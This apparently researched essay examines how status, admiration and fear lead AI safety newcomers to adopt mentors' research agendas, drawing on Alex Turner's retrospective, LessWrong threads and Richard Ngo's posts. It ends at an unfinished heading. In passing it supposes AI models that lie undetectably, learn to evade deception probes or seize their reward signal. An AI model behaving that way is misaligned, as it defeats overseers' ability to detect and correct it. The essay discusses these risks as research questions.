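# Status, belonging and the copying of research agendas in AI safety

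## What it means to copy a research agenda

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. People who enter its technical side usually join an existing line of work, often one associated with well-known researchers, rather than first working out for themselves what the problem is. They pick up its terms, its methods and its sense of what matters, as newcomers do in most sciences. The particular worry in AI safety is that they also pick up the confidence, and start telling others that an approach will reduce the risk, or that it can't, before they could defend the claim against a competent critic.

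People inside the field share the worry. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and asked what mistakes the field had made. Four answered that its members do not think enough for themselves, and one, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer to others without noticing. The sample is small and McLean chose it partly for convenience, but more than four may hold this view, since the topic did not come up in every interview.

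### What counts as an agenda

A research agenda is a line of work with its own account of the problem, its own vocabulary and a reason why the work should reduce risk from AI. People in the field call that reason a "theory of change". An agenda's framing is the set of concepts and assumptions used to describe the problem.

The boundaries of a research agenda are loose. Arb Research, a consultancy that publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety, sorted the work of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page lists three things that can hold an agenda together: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Arb also describes the 2025 list there as less "charisma-based" than the previous one, which suggests that some earlier entries were grouped by the appeal of their leaders.

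Three agendas from the survey give an idea of the range.

- Mechanistic interpretability takes trained neural networks apart. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody writes down the steps it ends up performing. Researchers look for "circuits", groups of components that carry out a recognisable computation, and then alter those components to check that the behaviour changes as they predicted. The hope is that engineers with such a wiring diagram could predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.
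- Agent foundations is mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers try to say exactly what an agent, a goal or a process of optimisation is. They hope to prove what any safe system would need, rule out designs that cannot work, and eventually describe one that stays safe even when it reflects on itself and changes itself.
- Scalable oversight concerns the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one version, debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, on the bet that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. In another, a weaker model supplies the training signal for a stronger one, and researchers measure where this breaks down.

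An interpretability researcher can find out within weeks whether an account of a circuit predicts what a small model does. It is harder to find out whether such accounts would expose a deceptive system far more capable than its overseers, because that system may not exist yet. If everything goes well, the catastrophe never happens, and nobody can say whose work prevented it. Much AI safety research also appears only on the field's own forums, and McLean reports the complaint that it therefore gets less peer review and lacks the feedback loops of a normal science.

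Experts disagree, and their disagreements last. Among McLean's interviewees, Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected purely theoretical projects to turn out like earlier ones, which he thought had not worked well. Evan Hubinger defended the earlier theory as the best work available before there were highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Agendas also come and go without a clear verdict. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, from 2023, recalls a warning that the field was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it had no agreed framework for defining the problem or judging progress. Five years after that warning, the live agendas had "changed completely". The same review criticizes the lack of a shared record of what researchers have abandoned and why. A newcomer often can't tell whether someone refuted an abandoned agenda or people just moved on.

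### Where newcomers meet agendas

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. These are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and they are probably low. One commenter noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years and suggested the real number could be 50 to 100% higher. The count also depends heavily on whom one includes. Arb Research counts more than 500 people on a single agenda, "iterative alignment", the routine training companies do to make their models behave as intended. If the analysis's growth rate of 21% a year has held, its technical count would be about 730 in late 2026.

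Many people read AI safety research before they meet anyone in the field. LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, has become the usual gathering place for alignment researchers. The community is a loose movement devoted to clear reasoning that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, new members must win "significant trust" from existing ones, and a job in alignment isn't enough to get in. Both sites show vote totals beside posts, so readers can see which ideas the regulars like.

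The best-known training programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with established mentors in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* counts 631 participants since late 2021 and reports that 75% of alumni now work in the field. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows, equal to about a ninth of the field's 2025 headcount. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes each "stream" as a group of fellows and mentors around a shared research agenda. Mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows. In one stream the project's direction is assigned, in another fellows choose from several projects, and in an agent foundations stream mentor and fellows settle on a topic by the second week.

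Fellows have little time to compare agendas. In the Anthropic stream, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors pitch projects and fellows get about a week to try them out before stating preferences. LASR Labs, a London programme whose next round runs for 13 weeks from January 2027, also sets aside one week for critically assessing a handful of projects, although it acknowledges in its announcement that learning to tell which are promising "often takes many years". The short trial is understandable, because twelve weeks is barely enough to produce a paper, but it means fellows have to commit to an agenda before they understand it, if they ever do.

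The companies that build the most capable models have safety teams, which supply many of the mentors. MATS notes that people from the Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit. A mentor can therefore be a teacher, referee and future colleague at once. Outsiders can't easily tell what some of these teams' agendas are. In its 2025 survey, Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only one researcher's personal views.

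Many people in the field also work and socialise in hubs, such as shared offices and event venues. Berkeley's largest is probably Constellation, which fills seven floors and houses more than 25 organisations. It advertises the spread of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and seldom write down, and its sample day for a resident founder includes coffee with an interpretability researcher, a lunch session with a policy visitor and dinner with people from the network. Constellation also has staff who support fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI, so programmes, companies and hubs overlap. An earlier Berkeley workspace, the Lightcone Offices, closed in 2023. London's equivalent is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023 and where LASR's participants work. Transformer found that nearly every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues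 or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company, so disagreeing with an agenda there can mean disagreeing with someone close to them.

### Standing, evidence and borrowed belief

Status is how highly a group regards a person. Prestige is status that people give freely for perceived skill or achievement, and the term extends to agendas and organisations. Status signaling is saying or doing something partly because of what it shows others about oneself, as when a newcomer uses a technical term that the conversation doesn't need. A person's in-group is the group they feel part of and want to be accepted by.

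Deference means believing or acting on a claim because someone else holds it. Its opposite, in this community's usage, is the inside view, a belief that a person holds through their own model and arguments. Forecasters use the phrase differently, for reasoning from the details of a case instead of from how often similar things have happened. The all-things-considered view is what the person believes after counting other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose a researcher's own arguments give agent foundations a 20% chance of proving important, while several careful colleagues say 60%. She might settle on 40%. Her inside view is then 20% and her all-things-considered view is 40%. She can honestly report either, but she causes confusion if she presents the 40% as the result of her own arguments alone.

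Conviction is unearned when it exceeds what the holder's own grasp of the arguments, and their reasons for trusting others, can support.

Social psychologists distinguish normative influence, which is going along with a group to be accepted or to avoid disapproval, from informational influence, which is going along because other people's opinion is evidence. Informational influence ought to be strong in a field where experiments settle so little, since newcomers have to rely heavily on other people's judgement. Normative influence can also reinforce itself. If most members privately doubt an agenda but each believes the others accept it, all of them may keep quiet, a state psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

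Three different motives for adopting a research agenda look alike from the outside. A newcomer under status pressure adopts it because agreeing makes the group think better of her. Someone who treats others' choices as evidence adopts it because capable people chose it and probably had reasons. Someone protecting a career adopts it because a job or a grant depends on it, whether or not anyone admires her for it. One way to tell these motives apart is to consider whether they would survive a change in circumstances. Status pressure should fade if nobody would ever learn what she thinks, and career pressure should fade if she had a guaranteed salary. The inference from others' choices would survive both changes. In practice the motives mix, and people may be poor judges of how much each one influences them.

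### A newcomer and four tests

Mira is a hypothetical software engineer who has read LessWrong for a year. She gets a place in a typical twelve-week interpretability programme, under a researcher whose posts she admires. In the first week she picks a project from the mentor's list. She trains a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is lying, and it works on a small model. By week four she talks easily about "features" and "circuits". When somebody at lunch asks why any of this matters, she answers that once people can read a model's internals they will catch deception before it does harm, and the others nod. In week nine she tells a visitor that testing models from the outside doesn't address the hard part of the problem, which is what her mentor always says. If asked, she would have put the chance that interpretability substantially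 reduces the risk at 30% when she arrived and 80% on her last day.

Mira's experiment explains only part of that rise. For the claim to hold, probes must detect lying itself rather than some accidental feature of the examples. They must also work on much larger models, and keep working if a model learns to lie without leaving a readable signal. Then somebody with authority has to act on the warning. Mira has evidence only about the first condition, from one small model. The rest of the increase came from her mentor's certainty, the nods around the table, and the fact that nobody there disagreed. Her mentor knows a great deal, so that certainty is some evidence. The nods are weaker evidence, because most of the people nodding had learned the argument in the same place she did.

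Four questions would show how much of the 80% she has earned.

1. Can she state the argument without its jargon? "Features give us deception detection" fails. A passing answer might be that a model can hold information showing its answer to be false, that this leaves a trace in its internal numbers, and that people who can read the trace can catch lies that look fine from outside. Put so plainly, the argument also shows her an assumption she may have missed, namely that the trace is always there to read.
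2. Can she name the strongest objection? "It might take too long" is a weak one. A sharper objection is that developers who train a model against a probe may teach it to lie in ways the probe misses, so that the tool fails just when they need it.
3. Can she say what result would change her mind? She might answer that she would lose much of her confidence if probes on large models caught no more lies than plain questioning did. If she would take every possible result as a reason to do more interpretability, evidence isn't what holds her confidence up.
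4. Can she use the framing to choose between two experiments? In one, she labels another thousand features in a small model. In the other, she takes a model that researchers have trained to conceal a fact and compares the probe with plain questioning. If the point is to catch deception, the second experiment tells her more, because the probe could lose. If she picks the first because her stream does that sort of thing, she has learned the words and little else.

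A bright fellow could memorise good answers to the first two in an evening. The fourth is harder to prepare for because the pair of experiments can be new each time. All four test only how well Mira understands the argument, so she could pass every one and still be wrong about interpretability.

Three months can also go better than Mira's did. Thomas Larsen, now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, says in a testimonial for MATS that before the programme he was studying a branch of agent foundations because he liked the mathematics, and had no inside view on which parts of alignment were important. He credits MATS with giving him a much deeper view of the problem. He describes the opposite path to Mira's, since he arrived with an agenda and developed his reasons during the programme. MATS chose the testimonial to attract applicants, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow.

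Mira could fail some of the tests and still be entitled to a good deal of confidence, if she trusts the right person on the right question and says so. "I can't defend this step, but my mentor has worked on it for eight years and has predicted several results in advance" is a respectable answer, and it tells the listener whom to ask next. But her reasons for trusting her mentor have to fit the claim. Her mentor has a long record of building probes, and failed experiments would have exposed any mistakes. Nobody yet has a record on whether probes will matter against far more capable systems, so trust alone can't justify 80% confidence that they will. Saying that she is relying on her mentor also avoids misleading the people she talks to. If ten fellows each present the same mentor's opinion as their own, the next newcomer will count eleven judgements, including the mentor's, when there is only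 one.

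## The view that admiration and fear distort what researchers think

Mira's experiment could explain only part of the confidence she gained in twelve weeks. One explanation for the rest is that newcomers absorb the opinions of researchers they admire and suppress their own doubts for fear of looking naive. People who hold this view think the harm goes well beyond researchers keeping quiet, because admiration and fear also affect which objections occur to a researcher and which hopeful ideas she lets herself take seriously.

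Other people can't observe the objections a researcher failed to think of, so the evidence for this view comes mostly from researchers' own accounts of what they later noticed they had been avoiding. The most detailed of these is Alex Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022).

### Turner's debt

Turner spent the last four years of his PhD on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He worked on impact measures, which penalise a system for disturbing its surroundings more than it needs to, and proved theorems about when gaining power is the best strategy for a wide range of goals. The PhD went well by academic standards, and two of his papers earned spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But he opened the retrospective with his mistakes, several of which concern what other people thought of him.

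Turner wanted to be more like three people: Yudkowsky; Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research; and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. They knew about general relativity, thermodynamics and information theory. Turner began learning analysis, geometry and topology, partly because he wanted the answers and partly because he felt he owed a debt and would be "in the red" until he reached their level. The list of subjects also comforted him because it meant he always knew what to do next, and he writes that he would have felt adrift without it.

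He also wrote to avoid criticism. As a beginner he had no idea what to work on and felt insecure about his credentials, so he decided to become respected first, because he thought other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. That was a reasonable plan for a beginner, but he kept seeking respect after that reason no longer applied. He worried about upvotes and about winning arguments, and he dreaded that a commenter would find one careless step and discredit a whole post.

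The third habit was reading through what he calls "a status lens". When a comment by a high-status person confused him, he assumed he was misreading it and skipped the confusing part. If asked, he would have agreed that too much modesty about one's own judgement is unproductive, but he didn't notice that this conflicted with how he read. It never occurred to him that a high-status person's claim was obviously wrong.

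This habit could easily make people confident without good reason. Suppose a reader can follow four of an argument's five steps. If a student wrote it, she asks for an explanation of the fifth and might discover that there isn't one. But if she admires the author, she blames herself and reads on. She ends up sharing the author's confidence without having noticed the objection, so she can't answer when a critic later asks her for the strongest case against the argument.

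By spring 2022 Turner was letting himself think that respected sources might be talking nonsense. One example was a textbook-style claim that dogs salivate at the sight of food without having to learn it. He doubted that a dog's genes could build in a food detector, and after about eight minutes of searching he found a lecture in which Pavlov described puppies raised only on milk. They produced no saliva when shown bread or meat. A reader then pointed out that the reflex might be to salivate at anything the dog recognises as food, and that the puppies had not yet learned to recognise bread. Turner had an answer, but the puppy experiment could not show whether it was right. His willingness to doubt had helped him quickly find that the claim was misleading, but he was left with a harder question about dogs than the one he started with.

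Status explains some of Turner's mistakes better than others. In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, advised him to write down an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt he wasn't ready and told himself he should read more papers first, which he now calls a rationalisation. He stayed with impact measures and power-seeking for too long because proving theorems felt good and the problems were well defined, and many researchers do the same without admiring anyone.

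He was not timid in general, either. In 2018 he decided he would rather be expelled from his university than miss an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he found a new advisor who would let him work on AI safety regardless of how it affected his funding. But he found it hard to contradict people in the group he was trying to join, even in his own head.

### A theory he wouldn't let himself believe

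Early in 2022 Quintin Pope brought Turner what Pope described as a new way of thinking about alignment. It grew out of questions such as why neuroscientists don't "wirehead" themselves (stimulate their own brains' reward systems directly). Alignment researchers have long worried that a capable AI would similarly seize control of its reward signal. Evolution cannot have given people a specific aversion to brain electrodes, which did not exist until recently. Yet something about how people form values leaves most of them not wanting to wirehead. If researchers understood that process, they might get AI systems to generalise in a similar way.

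After a few days Turner noticed that, on a gut level, he already expected Pope to be broadly right. He hadn't consciously let himself think so, because he thought a properly sceptical person wouldn't believe that alignment was solvable. He also noticed that he kept becoming more optimistic about the theory, and could predict that this would continue. He therefore raised his confidence straight away, since someone who can predict how further thought will change their view should change it now.

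He ended up giving about a 5% chance that this line of thinking was a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He promoted it because he thought a 5% chance of something so valuable was worth a roughly 95% chance of looking a little silly. Under his old attitude he would have waited until he understood every part and thought this was prudent, but in the retrospective he calls that kind of delay cowardice.

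Turner's calculation leaves out the time of everyone who reads about the theory, and a field in which everyone promoted their 5% ideas would be exhausting. But because he stated the 5%, readers can decide how much attention the theory deserves. Most newcomers who promote an agenda give readers less information.

The episode suggests that some of the field's pessimism could come from researchers' concern for how they look. If doubt looks rigorous and hope looks naive, they will lean towards doubt whatever the evidence is. Turner also caught himself in the opposite error. Once he had Pope's theory to hope for, he felt much worse about older approaches, including one of his own, although the new theory gave him no specific objection to any of them. He suspects that he never had much hope for them but could not bring himself to admit it while they were all he had. A wish not to despair is enough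 to produce this second error, even without an audience. His change of feeling also has a more ordinary explanation, since people who have just become excited about an idea tend to think less of its competitors.

### What the admired people were doing

Pope replied in the comments on *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that long-established researchers have status in the community, and that newcomers feel a pull to imitate and impress them. Newcomers end up thinking in the senior person's framing and preparing their work to survive criticism from within it, even when their own framing would take them further. He called the pressure doubly crippling because it affects private thought as well as speech, leaving researchers with fewer ideas of their own and less able to explain the ones they have.

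He described two bad responses when a senior person seems to have made a simple mistake. One is to assume the senior person must be right. The other is to present the mistake as a complicated one, because pointing out a simple one would be insulting. For example, a famous researcher mistakes a correlation for a cause, and a nervous junior colleague writes three pages about subtle conditions under which the inference might fail to generalise. She has partly raised the objection, but he can read all three pages without learning that he made an elementary error.

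Pope had a new theory, so he had a reason to want readers to believe that established researchers can be badly and obviously wrong. His description of the two responses is still useful, because readers can check their own drafts for them.

Shlegeris, one of the people Turner had been trying to catch up with, also replied, saying he felt "kind of bad" about his part in it. He loves studying science and enjoys finding analogies between it and his research. But he guessed that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have helped him more than an hour of science, and that he had learned the science largely because it was exciting and cool. When he offered Christiano an analogy from science, Christiano would usually say that he knew the same fact from mathematics or computing and had never heard of the scientific version. Nate Soares, another well-known alignment researcher, told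 Shlegeris that learning a lot of physics hadn't helped his research much. Shlegeris did not want fear of being judged to push people with no interest in science into studying it.

So Turner had less to catch up on than he thought. He had seen that impressive people knew physics and concluded that alignment researchers needed that sort of knowledge, but for Shlegeris physics was largely a hobby. Admirers can't easily tell which of a researcher's habits produce the good work, so they are liable to copy all of them. They could copy a research agenda in the same way, including a mentor's favourite examples and tone of certainty, which may have as little to do with the mentor's success as physics had to do with Shlegeris's.

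The admission is narrower than it first seems. Shlegeris regretted time spent on science and recommended more mathematics, which was mostly what Turner had studied. Turner lists mathematics among the things he was glad to have learned. His studying was partly worthwhile, even though the debt was a poor reason for it.

Other readers were divided. One, who had also worked on impact measures, said these social failures were all too common and had often been a hindrance. Another argued at length that most of the "mistakes" were just how people learn. Turner credited some of his recovery to online fiction by Yudkowsky, one of the three people he had felt indebted to. When a commenter praised him for showing the mindset Yudkowsky was looking for, another found this aggravating and said that thinking for yourself should include some scepticism about Yudkowsky's view of his own importance.

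### How one idea of good research takes over

Turner's story is about one person's habits. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a LessWrong feedback thread from December 2023, a participant described how such habits could shape the whole field. The argument starts from how hard it is to assess alignment research.

1. Since the field can't readily measure whether a piece of work reduces risk, its members rely on the opinion of high-status researchers to decide what counts as good.
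2. Newcomers therefore have a reason to replace the goal of doing good research with the goal of doing research that others recognise as good.
3. They gain status by doing the approved kind of work, and by holding beliefs that match those of the people who approve it.
4. Some of them eventually become the high-status researchers whose opinion defines good work, and the next newcomers face the same incentives.

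Everyone in this loop can be sincere. Suppose a field has two schools of thought, and 60% of its senior researchers belong to the first. Each generation replaces the last, and a newcomer's chance of becoming senior is proportional to the share of current seniors who belong to her school. If newcomers pick a school by tossing a coin, the next generation of seniors will also be 60% first school. If they instead choose schools in the same proportions as the current seniors, the first school's share of seniors will rise to about 69% in the next generation, 83% in the one after that, and 96% in the one after that, even though nobody has learned which school is right.

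The numbers are invented, but they show why the habits Turner describes would matter to people who don't share them. Biased promotion alone preserves an early lead, but when newcomers also copy, that lead grows into near-unanimity. An outsider who sees 96% agreement might well think it came from long and careful debate.

The participant supported the argument with remarks Turner had made in the same thread. Turner thought the community had congratulated itself on being ahead of everyone while getting very little done before about 2022. With medium confidence, he suggested that "taking ideas seriously", a virtue much praised on LessWrong, had generally meant being willing to change your life to suit powerful people in the community, and less often betting on your own unusual beliefs. With somewhat more confidence, he said that alignment theorists use words like "pre-paradigmatic" to protect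 their work from refutation, and he doubted it was a coincidence that many standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI takeoff has begun.

He also reported persuading people of some claim A, and that A implies B, only to find that they still didn't believe B, which he noted was unpopular. This would be good evidence of social pressure if it held up, but ordinary caution could also explain it. Someone who is 70% sure of A, 70% sure that B follows from it, and aware of no other reason to believe B should be only 49% sure of B. Someone with independent evidence against B may reasonably go back and doubt A. One could distinguish pressure from caution by checking whether people accept popular conclusions on equally uncertain premises, but Turner's remark doesn't include examples, and another participant asked him for some.

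Commenters disagreed about how much hero worship there is. One replied that Yudkowsky rarely comments any more, and that the frequent commenters don't attract much of it. Another pointed out that Turner's own dissenting posts had received hundreds of upvotes, and argued that votes represent the community better than a few unpleasant conversations do. That is a fair point against the idea that LessWrong simply punishes dissent. But Turner was already a prominent researcher by then, so his vote totals are weak evidence of how an unknown newcomer with the same opinions would have done. Votes may also not be independent judgements. A software developer in the thread, who could no longer follow the technical posts, wondered whether people were upvoting posts they couldn't assess because they assumed the posts must be important.

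The thread also gives a reason not to take reports of social pressure at face value. One long-standing writer said he no longer posted his strange ideas straight away because he expected a depressing reception, and he quoted a hostile comment that had attracted plenty of agreement. Another participant had read the same comment as an objection to a bad style of argument rather than to the idea. Being discouraged from voicing an idea can feel much the same as being criticised for arguing it badly, and the first explanation is easier to accept.

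### Ngo on flinching

Turner worried about looking foolish in front of other researchers. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes a fear of criticising people with real power. His account appears in an August 2026 instalment of *What just happened?*, a series of posts about how alignment researchers helped to speed up AI development. He wants the people involved, including himself, to say honestly what went wrong.

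While preparing the post, he reread an earlier one by Adam Shimi, one of the few from before ChatGPT to question the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He found he had given it a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one on LessWrong. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how "sycophantic" he was. The downvote affected more than his own opinion, because votes help decide which posts other people see.

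Ngo's second example is from 2022 or 2023, when he heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argue that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that existing methods can't fully exploit. If an overhang builds up, a later discovery could put all of it to use at once and produce a sudden jump in what AI can do, so Altman's argument favored using it up early. Ngo took the argument seriously. He now says he was flinching from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. Then he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power that the argument had treated as a danger. The news shocked him because it contradicted Altman's stated reasons more sharply than anything he had been able to consider.

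That last detail supports Pope's claim about private thought, because Ngo describes a man who couldn't suspect his boss, rather than one who had suspicions and kept quiet.

According to Ngo, this kind of flinching is especially damaging in AI safety because arguments about what will reduce risk leave people so much room to choose. Someone who wants to speed up algorithmic progress can say that hardware is the real limit, so better algorithms will make little difference in the long run. Someone who wants more investment in AI can point to a different limit. Each argument sounds sensible alone, but if people use such arguments to justify speeding up every ingredient of progress, none of those ingredients can be relied on as a limit. Evidence seldom settles these questions quickly, and in the meantime a researcher can go on believing whichever argument suits her employer.

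Ngo gives the example of a 2021 OpenAI project to teach a language model to browse the web. He remembers hearing a safety case for it, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. The work led to ChatGPT, whose release Ngo considers one of the events that most accelerated AI. The safety case wasn't absurd, and Ngo can't show that anybody accepted it out of a wish for approval. He can speak with more authority about his own reasons for joining OpenAI, which were in large part money, prestige and proximity to power. He expects that most of those who joined earlier cared less about prestige, but that similar emotional drives distorted their reasoning too.

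His testimony does not separate the effect of status from that of other motives. Altman ran the company that employed him, so a wish to protect his career would also have discouraged suspicion. His fear about the downvoted post was partly a fear of losing influence over OpenAI. A guaranteed salary might have reduced his flinching, and complete privacy might have reduced it further, but he doesn't claim to know by how much.

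In the comments on Ngo's post, Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment theory, argued that people rarely decide to trade their principles for status or money. Instead, their beliefs drift until the rewarding choice looks harmless, or even helpful. He said that at a retreat in early 2023, his research group spotted some easy ways to make language models more capable, but published nothing about them and went back to theory. The group got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble keeping people and raising money. The story shows that researchers can resist these incentives, and also why fewer might do so than would like to. Another commenter, who could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, said that not wanting to die made the choice easy.

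A commenter on an earlier post in the *What just happened?* series offers a competing explanation, that people are simply very bad at strategy and philosophy. The commenter's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For years it planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might have included just one philosopher. The people at MIRI were leading opinion in the field at the time, so it's hard to see whose disapproval could have frightened them into that plan. If confident, independent people make mistakes on this scale, a mistaken agenda with many followers isn't by itself a sign that admiration or fear misled them.

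### Who the witnesses are

The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* roughly indicate how widely people share the worry. Four of McLean's 17 experts, interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, complained of too little independent thought. They felt that members of the community were too ready to adopt the views of a small group of leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Jamie Bernardi added that AI safety now has a major voice in policy, so errors by those few people could reach governments. Filan complained that newcomers look for the most official way to get involved, or for whatever the community approves of.

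Other complaints came up more often. Nine of the 17 objected to the field's reliance on long theoretical arguments and eight to its insularity. The three complaints overlap, since an insular group has fewer people who might contradict its leaders. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the people closest to Yudkowsky had little chance to dispute the charge.

McLean interviewed Turner, who spoke of "hero worship". Turner's account therefore appears in the retrospective, the LessWrong thread and the interviews. Pope was promoting a theory with Turner, and Filan was the friend who had urged Turner to think the whole problem through in 2019. McLean also interviewed Ngo. These people may all be right, but their repeated appearances are not separate pieces of evidence.

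The timing of the accounts also matters, because people who have left an agenda need to explain how they came to believe it, and blaming social pressure is kinder to themselves than saying they thought carefully and were wrong. Turner dates most of his discoveries to the spring of 2022, just when Pope's theory was changing his mind about alignment, and he explained his old beliefs after he had stopped holding them. Had he stayed with impact measures and done well, he might have described the same years of study as an apprenticeship and the same caution as rigour. Ngo likewise wrote after leaving OpenAI, in a series arguing that the approach he had once worked within had failed.

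Turner's later experience suggests a limit to this explanation. In January 2025 he gave up on a method for making language models more truthful. He had expected it to work because of his own ideas about how models behave, but simple written instructions to the model did at least as well. He counted the result as slight evidence against the theory that he and Pope had developed. As the results came in, he felt himself straining to explain them away, and when he asked himself what hurt most, he answered that it was losing a bet. No admired senior researcher was telling him what to think this time, but attachment to his own idea was enough to produce much the same resistance.

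The choice of whether to write about copying can bias the evidence in either direction. A researcher who copied her mentor's agenda and turned out to be right has no mistakes to confess, so published confessions probably make copying look worse than it is. But anyone whose reading is still shaped by status is unlikely to know it, and anyone who does know may be too nervous to say so. In the 2023 thread, Turner admitted some dread that posting his criticisms might lose him social capital with the moderators. He had reported good progress in getting over such fears more than a year earlier, and by 2023 he could withstand the loss far more easily than most newcomers.

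## The view that copying admired researchers is how people learn

One reader who had also been through a PhD thought Turner was being too hard on himself, and told him that most of his "mistakes" were just how people learn. On this view, newcomers to AI safety copy the people they admire because copying is the easiest way to learn what those people know.

The reader responded to Turner's criticisms of himself by arguing that if people have learned anything from years of thinking about alignment, a newcomer should learn it too, and the well-known researchers probably know a good deal of it. Wanting to impress a teacher works well at the start, the reader said, though saying so may be unfashionable among rationalists. Beginners have to build credibility by making careful claims they can back up, and later they can choose which ideas to support with it. The reader thought Turner gave a good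 example of this when he risked his established reputation by promoting Pope's theory.

The reader also worried that newcomers might conclude from the retrospective that catching up, caution and deference are mistakes, and try to work everything out alone from the first day. That sounds like a terrible way to approach almost any subject.

This defence works best for knowledge that people have already tested. A new interpretability researcher who copies an experienced colleague's way of checking a probe for accidental features of the data will avoid errors the colleague once made. The defence works less well for opinions about which agenda will reduce risk. The reader thought it would be weird if alignment had no established facts by now, but didn't name any.

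### When the confused person is the one who is wrong

The reader's most useful argument is that a student should defer less to respected researchers as her PhD progresses. When a passage by one of them makes no sense to her, either she has misunderstood it or the researcher has made a mistake. Early in a PhD, the first explanation is usually right. Later she misunderstands less, so the second becomes more likely.

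Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a student reads 1,000 passages by respected researchers, and 50 of them contain a real mistake.

| Stage | Sound passages that confuse her | Flawed passages that confuse her | Chance that a confusing passage is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 570 of 950 | 35 of 50 | 6% |
| Third year | 95 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 30% |
| After the PhD | 19 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 70% |

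The last column shows what share of the passages that confuse her are flawed, which is 35 out of 605 in the first year. The number of mistakes she notices rises only from 35 to 45 over the years, and nearly all of the change in that share comes from sound work no longer confusing her. If she notices 45 of the 50 mistakes, her confusion is more often the author's fault than her own once fewer than 45 of the 950 sound passages, or just under 5%, confuse her. From then on she should stop assuming that the fault is hers.

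The answer also depends on how often respected people are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 passages contained mistakes, the same first-year student would be confused by 210 flawed passages and 420 sound ones, so a third of her confusions would be the author's fault. Deference that suits a settled branch of mathematics could therefore be much too strong for alignment.

The model supports Turner's guess that he was probably the one misreading. But he then skipped the confusing part, and a student who does that never finds out what she misunderstood, so the 570 doesn't come down. She could finish her PhD with a graduate's confidence but no better judgement than she had in her first year. A beginner can assume that she is probably wrong and still ask. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has led a team at Google DeepMind, recommends a low bar for asking dumb questions. By his rough estimate,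 the questioner learns something 90% of the time because the other person is right, and the other person has missed something the remaining 10%.

### Respect in exchange for access

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offered an evolutionary explanation of why people admire and copy skilled people.

1. Some people in a group are better than others at things worth learning, such as hunting. Learners who pick out the best and copy them do better than learners who copy whoever is nearest.
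2. Copying a complicated skill properly takes a lot of time close to the skilled person. Learners therefore evolved a disposition to flatter and please the people they want to learn from, who put up with their company in return.
3. Once many learners do this, newcomers can see who gets the most deference. Someone who can't yet judge hunting can start with the hunter everyone else is listening to.

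The third step depends on the first. *Formalising prestige bias* explains that signs such as how often a person is copied can come from that person's real success, because early learners chose to copy people who were doing well. If the early learners were only guessing who was doing well, later learners who use these signs are relying on that guess.

Henrich and Gil-White also proposed an explanation for indiscriminate copying. A great hunter may owe his success to his bow, his tracking, his sleep or a diet that keeps his eyesight sharp, and a boy watching him can't tell which. It makes sense for the boy to copy everything, including the lucky charm, because a useless charm does him little harm and missing the important habit does him a lot. This makes Turner's reading list look more reasonable, since he could not have known that physics was mostly Shlegeris's hobby. Copying another researcher's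 certainty does more harm than copying a useless habit, though, because other people take that certainty for evidence.

The theory holds that learners defer to someone in return for learning from them, so it matters whether they get anything in return. A MATS fellow gets a mentor's attention for twelve weeks. Someone who defers just as much to a famous researcher she knows only through forum posts gets no more teaching than any other reader. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the evidence on the theory, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) noted a related difficulty that arises when a crowd already defers to one person. Each new admirer then has little chance of learning from that person directly, so deferring may hardly be worth it.

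This theory also distinguishes prestige from dominance, which people gain by force or threat. According to *The Big Man Mechanism*, a study of university sports teams found that players' rankings on the two were unrelated, and that prestigious players tended to be kind, even-tempered and often asked for advice. In AI safety one person can have both, since a fellow's mentor may later decide whether to hire that fellow.

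### What happened when researchers tested the theory

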